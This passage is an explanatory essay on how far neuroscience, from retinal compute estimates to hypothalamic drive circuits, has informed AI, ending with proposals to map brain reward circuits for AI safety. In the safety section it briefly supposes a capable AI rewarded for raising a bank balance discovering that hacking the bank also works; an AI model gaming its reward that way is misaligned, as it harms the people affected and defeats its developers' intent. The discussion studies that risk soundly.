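Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the retina for a more limited purpose. He wanted to know how fast a computer must be to match a brain. He took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion at about a million places, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so the total is

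1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000 million instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up the retina's estimate gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. In 1998 Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

The result depends heavily on scaling by volume. The retina has more than 100 million cells and the brain has about 86 billion neurons, so scaling by cell count gives a factor below 1,000 and an estimate more than 100 times lower. But Moravec's starting figure may be too low, because ganglion cells do much more than detect edges and simple motion. Kurzweil's own figure for the whole brain was 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

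Joe Carlsmith reviewed such estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Scaling up from a known part of the brain was one of the four methods he considered. Another multiplies the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second by an assumed number of operations per signal, which gave him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He also used the brain's energy consumption to look for an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, which might be very hard to write. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 percent.

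Hardware is therefore probably no longer the obstacle. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. But researchers still need to know which circuit to run on it.

Estimates like these also suggest how differently AI and brains reach their abilities. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain would do about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times as many, to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Developers partly made up for not knowing the brain's methods by using more computation and far more text than any person could read.

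### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Although sensory circuits are an unusual sample, a forecaster might still hope to learn about thought from them. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all areas of the cortex do much the same thing. In his view, the visual cortex is visual only because the eyes are connected to it. If this uniform-cortex hypothesis is right, working out the algorithm of one sensory area would also provide the algorithm for planning and language. Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* adopts a version of the hypothesis, describing the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, as about 300 million copies of one pattern recogniser.

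The best-known evidence comes from ferrets that Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on as newborns, so that fibres from the eye grew into the relay that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes, and many of its cells came to respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in V1 do.

A second experiment, published in 2000, tested what the animals experienced. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During training, they showed the light where the normal side would process it. Then they showed the light where only the rewired side could process it. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they seemed to be seeing with their auditory cortex.

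Evidence from people blind from an early age bears more directly on thought. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in some studies when they listen to sentences or recall words. In 2004 Amir Amedi and colleagues asked blind volunteers to think of a verb to go with each noun they heard. Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made them produce more wrong verbs, which suggests that this area was helping with a language task.

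Other evidence points to differences between areas. The rewired ferrets' map of line angles was less orderly than a normal one. In macaques, the typical excitatory cell in parts of the prefrontal cortex has more than ten times as many spines as its counterpart in V1. Spines are the small outgrowths that receive most excitatory synapses. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute compared gene activity in cells from V1 and from a frontal motor area in mice. They found most types of inhibitory cell in both areas but most types of excitatory cell in only one.

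These findings don't rule out a common learning algorithm across the cortex. Convolutional networks and transformers have very different architectures, but engineers train both with backpropagation. The cortex might likewise combine one learning rule with several architectures. If so, knowing the rule wouldn't be enough to build a reasoning system, just as knowing backpropagation in 1989 wasn't enough to build a language model.

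A more basic problem with treating the hypothesis as a reason for optimism is that engineers haven't extracted a learning algorithm from any sensory area. A model that predicts how V1 responds to pictures describes V1 in an adult, but not the learning rule that shaped it, which is what Mountcastle's followers expect other areas to share. The retina and the cochlea are even less helpful because learning does little to shape their circuits, so engineers could copy them successfully for decades without discovering how the cortex learns.

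### Byrnes's shortcut

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people can find the cortex's learning algorithm without first explaining the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), he accepts that evolved circuits can be hopelessly hard to understand, such as a chip design that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996, through random variation and selection, to tell two tones apart. A few of the chip's logic cells had no wired path to its output, yet the chip stopped working when Thompson disabled them.

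Byrnes argues that a poorly understood mechanism can still have a simple function. Biologists can't fully explain how the lobster's stomach circuit works, but it maintains a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of Python.

He applies the same reasoning to the neocortex, which he views as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict its inputs and uses the predictions to choose rewarding actions. On this view, anything else it does must help with that job, so there should be an explanation clear enough to program. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with no useful content and acquires it during life. The rest, including the brainstem, contains inborn reactions, many of which he expects to have no tidy explanation.

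Byrnes therefore concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to discover than those of a microscopic worm's 100-neuron nervous system, because it is clearer what would count as success. People know roughly what they want from intelligence, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. But nobody can list everything the worm's neurons evolved to do, since some quirk might help only in a situation that arises once in several generations. Byrnes agrees that any single behaviour of the worm, such as fleeing from a predator, would be much easier to explain than human intelligence.

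The lobster example is convincing because "keep up a rhythm" is nearly a full specification. But "predict and seek reward" fits an enormous number of possible programs, including many that learn far too slowly to be useful, and finding the good ones is the hard part. Byrnes's argument also assumes that the neocortex is fairly uniform, so the evidence of differences between areas counts somewhat against it.

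His argument doesn't depend on success with sensory circuits. If he is right, a researcher might find the algorithm by combining psychology, machine learning and a moderate amount of neuroscience, even if no one understood the retina. Language models have since partly supported his view. A basic transformer and its training program fit in a few hundred lines of code, so a simple learning program can acquire very complicated skills. But these models also show that the learning program doesn't have to be the one the brain uses.

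### How AI got from vision to language

Vision was the first great success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, and the design of vision networks drew a good deal on the visual cortex. But AI as a whole succeeded at some cognitive tasks before it succeeded at vision. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist was proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, fifteen years before the vision network AlexNet.

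Moravec had described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. His explanation was that evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought for only a small fraction of that time. People therefore find seeing easy even though it takes a great deal of computation.

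If Moravec's explanation is right, progress on sensory tasks is a poor guide to how difficult cognitive tasks will be. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with his estimate of the brain's computing power, which assumes that each cubic centimetre of the brain does as much useful calculation as the same volume of highly refined retina.

Someone who predicted from AlexNet's success in 2012 that neural networks would go on to master language would have been right. But the parts of AlexNet's approach that carried over to language were mainly backpropagation, large datasets and fast graphics chips. The small filters and pooling layers borrowed from the visual cortex mattered much less. Closer copies of sensory circuits, such as the silicon retina and the electronic cochlea, led to better sensors and sound processing, but not to programs that reason.

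The transformer also developed mostly through engineering. In the early 2010s, translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, which lost too much of long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, working with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, gave the network access to every word of the original, weighted by its relevance to the next word of the translation. Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came from his English lessons at school, where his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the name "attention".

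In 2017 a team at Google built a language model that kept attention but dropped word-by-word reading. Instead of 1,000 steps in strict order, a text of 1,000 words now required a million comparisons (1,000 × 1,000), and graphics chips can do huge numbers of those at once. The change made training much faster and let developers use far more text. The design suits a chip much better than a brain, which hears words one after another and can't hold a thousand of them in mind at once.

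Neuroscientists disagree about how much transformers owe to neuroscience. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has called transformers almost a counterexample to the idea that neuroscience leads AI. Yet he is also a corresponding author on the paper by Fellous and colleagues, which traces transformer attention to a principle of the cortex, that a brain must direct its limited resources to the inputs that matter. Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* also credits human attention with inspiring attention in neural networks. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, argues that neuroscientists discovered the mechanism and computer scientists rediscovered it.

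Bahdanau's recollection suggests a modest version of these claims. He drew on his experience of shifting his gaze, which is a behaviour, and didn't need to know about the circuits behind it. If computer scientists rediscovered attention, as Murray says, then neuroscientists described it first, but their work didn't lead to its use in AI. Fellous and colleagues blur this distinction. They describe AI's main ideas as insights that engineers extracted from specific findings in neuroscience, but their list includes temporal-difference learning, which they say Sutton and Barto developed independently.

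After the transformer was introduced, AI researchers relied even less on the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that optimism about brain-inspired AI may have peaked in 2013 with DeepMind's Atari player. By around 2020, many researchers had accepted what Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple, general methods tend to work best as computing power grows.

### Thought, physical skill and learning in late 2026

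On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

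Progress on everyday technical work has also been fast. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, mostly software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and METR finds that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

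Companies publish little about the design of their newest models, but none has credited these results to a circuit copied from association cortex. This is strong evidence that AI doesn't need such copies, at least for mathematics, programming and language, but it doesn't prove that AI can do every cognitive task without them.

The results also count against one attempt to predict AI's limits from the division of labour in the human brain. Fellous and colleagues point out that the brain handles language and reasoning in separate systems, and suggest that AI built around language may face limits that language tests don't reveal. Mathematics was a natural place to expect such a limit, but models got past it, possibly with help from training on problems with checkable answers and from tools such as Lean.

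Fellous and colleagues' paper, dated April 2026, makes two stronger claims about what current AI lacks, one of which concerns physical skill. They call the gap a new form of Moravec's paradox, since AI can pass a bar exam but can't clear a dinner table. No existing system, they write, can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They think scaling up present methods is unlikely to be enough, and recommend designing bodies and controllers together, as evolution did, and training robots to predict the results of their own actions.

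Robots have improved since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced on 10 November, describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success in a proof of concept. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

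So Fellous and colleagues' claim that AI cannot interact with the physical world is no longer accurate. Their kitchen example is still a fair challenge, because a production line presents the same few parts repeatedly, and a simulated robot that fails 39 times in 100 isn't ready for a home. But the fact that a general language model can control a body at all suggests that present methods may carry over to physical skill further than they expected.

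Fellous and colleagues' claim about learning has held up better. They write that a doctor improves with every patient, whereas a model is generally frozen when its training ends. Developers let models look up documents and work with very long texts, but Fellous and colleagues regard these as workarounds because the model itself doesn't change. METR's November results show how much the workarounds can achieve: the best public model can complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, without updating its weights. The results don't show that completing one such task would make the model better at the next.

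Neuroscience may still have something to offer AI here. Fellous and colleagues propose several memory systems that learn at different speeds, with chemical-like signals that control when each one learns. Both ideas come from research on the hippocampus, the cortex and the dopamine system, and neither depends on a copy of the retina. If they succeed, they will be further examples of copied computation or loose inspiration. They might also prove unnecessary, just as AI did not need a copied reasoning circuit to do mathematics.

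### Which way the ideas have flowed

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to study how much neuroscience and AI still draw on each other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he describes a connection that is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

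The Transmitter also published two replies. One argues that citations underestimate neuroscience's influence, because people carry ideas between fields without always citing them. Demis Hassabis, for example, earned a doctorate in neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind. The other reply points out that the number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising. That number can rise while their share of all AI papers shrinks. If brain-inspired papers doubled while AI papers as a whole grew tenfold, their share would fall by four-fifths.

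Both replies are reasonable claims about influence in general, but they give little support to the forecast that copying sensory circuits will lead to copying cognitive ones. A field that mainly borrows classical concepts isn't progressing from copying the retina to copying the prefrontal cortex. Another essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, predicts that AI will keep moving away from neuroscience.

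AI may now help neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Singer (2026) interviewed David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who holds a post at Stanford and has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The interview suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. If AI speeds up the tracing of neurons, the design of experiments and the search for theories, it could weaken Allen's complexity brake. AI that can already do cognitive tasks might then help engineers copy the brain's cognitive circuits.

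Gershman takes a similar view of the past in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*. He concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. In a passage Murray quotes, he says the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve, because engineers are paid to solve problems, not to explain the brain.

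By the same reasoning, engineers would find the brain's solutions more useful if they had to work under the brain's constraints. When Harvard founded the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, its directors didn't follow Gershman's suggestion to limit the power used for computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs.

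## Mapping the brain's drives for the sake of AI safety

Some researchers want maps of the brain to make AI safer rather than more capable. They hope to learn how brains come to care about other people and to build something similar into AI systems. The most useful regions for this are probably the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.

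### A part that learns and a part that steers

The argument comes mainly from Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem is the large part that acquires its content during life, and it includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which run reflexes and supply innate drives such as hunger. In terms of temporal-difference learning, the steering subsystem provides the reward r, and the learning subsystem works out the values V.

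On this view, a squirrel and a person can learn different things with similar algorithms. In Byrnes's deliberately simple example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's brainstem rewards high social status.

The division also explains why the brain has two visual systems. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise birds, but which neurons will do so isn't fixed in advance, so the genome can't specify a connection from them to an escape circuit. It can instead connect that circuit to a cruder detector in the midbrain, which is always in the same place.

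Kindness is harder to explain, because an innate circuit has no access to learned ideas such as friendship or debt. Hunger is much simpler. In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes describes hypothalamic neurons that respond to three hormones: ghrelin from an empty stomach excites them, while peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells inhibit them. A crude version would be

hunger = a · ghrelin − b · peptide YY − c · leptin

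where a, b and c are positive constants. Nobody can yet write the corresponding line for compassion, which would need some innate way of detecting that another person is in distress.

### Why the order of discovery might matter

Byrnes's argument for studying drives first goes roughly like this:

1. Most human ability comes from the learning subsystem, so people who understood its algorithms could soon build very capable AI.
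2. What that AI tried to do would depend on its rewards.
3. It would probably need a few human-like drives, such as curiosity, but it could be highly intelligent without social ones.
4. Developers would therefore tend to leave social drives out and reward whatever they wanted done, such as increasing a bank balance. A sufficiently capable system might discover that hacking the bank also works.
5. If researchers already understood human social drives, developers could give the AI an edited version of them.

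Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the drives first and the cortex much later. He complains that the opposite is happening, because nearly all the neuroscientists with the most talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

His evidence for the third step is that some people with little compassion or guilt can still understand science and carry out elaborate plans. He concedes that they probably have some social instincts, since they seem more interested in manipulating people than objects. Their example therefore shows that intelligence doesn't require the usual set of social drives, though it may still require some.

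### What a wiring map reveals about each part

Byrnes expects connectomes to help explain drives much more than learning. The connections in an adult's cortex largely record what that individual has learned, like the weights of a trained network, which are only indirect evidence of how the training program works. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the genome sets most of the wiring, so a map would show the design itself. These regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Researchers rarely trace one by hand unless a disease such as obesity gives them a reason to, so a cheap map of all of them would fill many gaps at once.

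The fly's motion detector, whose wiring is also largely innate, supports part of this argument. But Lappalainen and colleagues needed to know that circuit's function as well as its wiring, and nobody can state the function of a compassion circuit as precisely. Byrnes agrees that a map would still leave a lot of interpretation and follow-up experiments to do.

Hypothalamic neurons also use neuropeptides heavily, and in the worm these carry signals between cells that share no synapse. A map of the wiring alone may therefore miss more of what matters in the hypothalamus than in the fly's eye. Byrnes would like maps that also show the peptides and their receptors.

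He expects the drive circuits to be harder to understand than the cortex, which he sees as many copies of a similar design. Recent cell atlases of the mouse brain fit this expectation. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that areas of the cortex mostly reuse the same types. They describe the relation between the number of neurons N and the number of types T as a power law:

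T = c · Nᵏ

The exponent k is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. With hypothetical exponents of 0.2 and 1.1, ten times as many neurons would mean 1.6 times as many types in a learning region and 12.6 times as many in a steering region. Chen and Macosko think steering regions need this variety because each job has its own requirements. Swallowing, for example, involves dozens of muscles and has to be timed around breathing.

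Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring their interpretation of the atlases and for helping with the writing, so that interpretation is not independent of him, although the atlases' evidence about cell types is. A variety of cell types doesn't always make a region hard to understand. The retina has dozens of types and is among the best-understood parts of the brain. Distinct types can even help, because researchers can use genetic differences to switch on one type at a time. In rodents, researchers have identified cells that drive thirst, itch and nausea this way. Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that a fairly complete outline of the human hypothalamus might take only a few thousand lines of code.

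### What researchers have mapped in mice

Researchers have catalogued the cells of the mouse hypothalamus well but know much less about its connections. *HypoMap*, published in 2022, combines measurements of gene activity in 384,925 cells. *From identity to function*, a review of feeding circuits, describes a project that traced the fibres of 7,180 neuropeptide-producing neurons across the whole brain and sorted them into 31 patterns. In about half of the patterns, the fibres run mainly to forward areas such as the cortex and striatum, and in the rest they run to the midbrain and the brainstem areas below it.

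These maps can lead to experiments on drives. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) made a spatial atlas of the paraventricular nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, and identified genetic markers for cells that send fibres to particular places. Mice gained weight when the researchers silenced one cell type, which reduces eating through its connections to a brainstem area. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* reconstructs whole neurons from the locus coeruleus of four mice. This small brainstem nucleus supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical involved in alertness.

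None of this amounts to a connectome, since knowing where a fibre ends doesn't show which cells it contacts. The MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex shows half a billion individual synapses, but it covers only a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain. Princeton University (2025) reported that people were still correcting the software's tracing. Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem "still largely unmapped".

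A dataset from a seven-day-old zebrafish covers a whole vertebrate brain at the level of synapses, with more than 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses. Fish that young show little social behaviour, so the map is more likely to help explain hunger or escape than attachment.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a five-year, $150 million American programme to map five mammal brains. These would come from a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). They write that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, and they hope that comparing species with different social lives will reveal the circuits behind those differences.

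With only one brain from most of these species, researchers would struggle to distinguish differences between species from differences between individuals. Voles and mice also differ in many ways besides pair bonding, so they would have to test any candidate circuit by switching it on or off in living animals.

### The 2024 roadmap

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluate seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Three of the seven depend most on understanding brain circuits. They call Byrnes's work a valuable synthesis but don't assess it separately, because it overlaps with their other proposals.

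The first proposal is to copy the robustness of the senses. An adversarial attack can make a network classify a chihuahua as a microwave, but it doesn't fool people. Mineault and colleagues suggest training networks to predict sensory neurons, then working out what makes the neurons' responses so stable. They estimate from earlier studies that explaining 80 percent of the predictable variance in a neuron's responses to natural images would take about 3 hours of recording in monkey V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in monkey V4.

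They also simulated the transfer of robustness, using an attack-resistant network as a stand-in for the brain. A second network that learned only the first one's answers classified 45 percent of attacked examples correctly. When it also learned to match the first network's internal activity, it reached 62 percent. But ordinary adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked examples, reached 68 percent, and adding the simulated brain data improved that by at most about one point. In a test with photographs, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as noise in the activity data increased. The roadmap concludes that brain recordings offer only a narrow direct route to robust AI, although the principles behind the brain's robustness might inspire better methods.

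The later OmniMouse results support the roadmap's call for more recordings, but predicting neural activity well is still far from making a vision system hard to fool.

Inferring the brain's training goals is closer to what Byrnes wants. One method is to train networks on different goals and see which network best matches the brain. Mineault and colleagues find this method too imprecise for now. For example, networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English matched the brain activity of English speakers equally well. Gokce and colleagues later found a plateau in vision networks, which adds to the doubt about this method.

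Another method is to work backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal the error δ in temporal-difference learning, rearranging the formula gives the reward:

r = δ + V(now) − γ · V(next)

On the third trial of the earlier juice example, the error was 0.25, the value V was 0.75 and nothing followed, so the inferred reward is 1, which is correct. But nobody can read V directly, and a researcher who estimated it at 0.5 would infer a reward of only 0.75. Rewards also change with the body's state. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once an animal has drunk enough. Dopamine neurons also don't all carry the same signal.

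Some rewards also depend on learning. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons later fire more when its own singing sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. Human moral standards might become rewarding in a similar way, in which case a map of innate drives would explain only part of them. The roadmap describes the search for the brain's goals as promising but limited by poor data on innate rewards, especially social ones.

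The third proposal, a detailed simulation of a human brain, would copy the drives along with everything else. Mineault and colleagues consider it perhaps the most direct route to human-like AI, but unattractive in the short term. Mapping one human brain with electron microscopy would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. For a mouse brain, human correction of the tracing would take up more than 97 percent of the budget. They hope to avoid most of that cost by giving each neuron its own combination of molecular labels, visible under a light microscope, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. If this makes human correction unnecessary, they estimate that mapping a mouse brain might cost $7 million, plus $10 million upfront for equipment.

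Marblestone and Payne, who also co-wrote the roadmap, give a near-term figure of about $30 million. Payne heads E11 Bio, which is developing the method, so these estimates may be optimistic. But part of the technology now exists. In 2025, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* showed that researchers can use light microscopes to trace circuits down to individual synapses in physically expanded tissue. Simulation is further behind, as Minnick and colleagues' mixed results with the fly showed.

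### Objections and replies

Nobody built today's language models on this plan. Byrnes expected such models to stop improving before they could transform the world, and thought that if he was wrong, they would do so too soon for any other research programme to matter. Results in mathematics and programming from late 2026 show no sign of such a plateau. By his reasoning, a five-year mapping project could finish too late to influence the first very powerful systems.

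Language models do learn from rewards. After training a model on text, developers usually adjust it with a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Chen and Macosko think this is a poor substitute for the many opposing drives that keep an animal's behaviour in balance. Marblestone and Payne say the adjustment may change what a model does without changing its underlying goals.

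But developers, unlike evolution, can describe kindness in words and have another model grade behaviour against the description. Evolution couldn't do this because the genome can't refer to ideas that the cortex hasn't learned yet. The brain's solution would be most valuable if the developers' approach produced systems like some people Byrnes describes, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but don't care about the answers.

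Drives that evolved for one way of life can also fail in another. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so climate change has put the migration out of step with plant growth. An AI with human drives would be much further from the conditions those drives evolved in, with no body to feed and perhaps many copies of itself. People with normal social instincts also start wars and favour their own groups, as Mineault and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend copying selected properties of the brain, and Byrnes likewise wants to edit the drives before using them.

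Editing a drive requires knowing which parts of it matter. People show no concern for microorganisms, for example, so a much more capable AI with human instincts might show none for people. Byrnes doubts that kindness depends on similarity, since dogs can be friendly to humans and even goats. This offers some reassurance about differences between species, but not about a large gap in intelligence, because dogs aren't vastly more intelligent than the people they like.

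A detailed map might also hasten the capable AI that Byrnes wants to delay. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI and connectomics together to produce sophisticated simulations of neural circuits, and a project to simulate a whole brain would probably produce useful simulations of its parts first. Developers could combine these with ordinary machine learning to build a more capable system without the human drives. So far, networks with the fly's wiring have competed poorly with ordinary AI, which supports Byrnes's view that developers can learn little from wiring alone about how to build a better learner. But the fly is weak evidence about the human cortex, and developers could learn more from maps combined with recordings of learning.

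Whole-brain mapping also makes the order of discovery difficult to control. Marblestone and Payne's plan would produce a complete mouse connectome, including the cortex, by the end of the second year, and would concentrate on labelling the reward circuits in the third.
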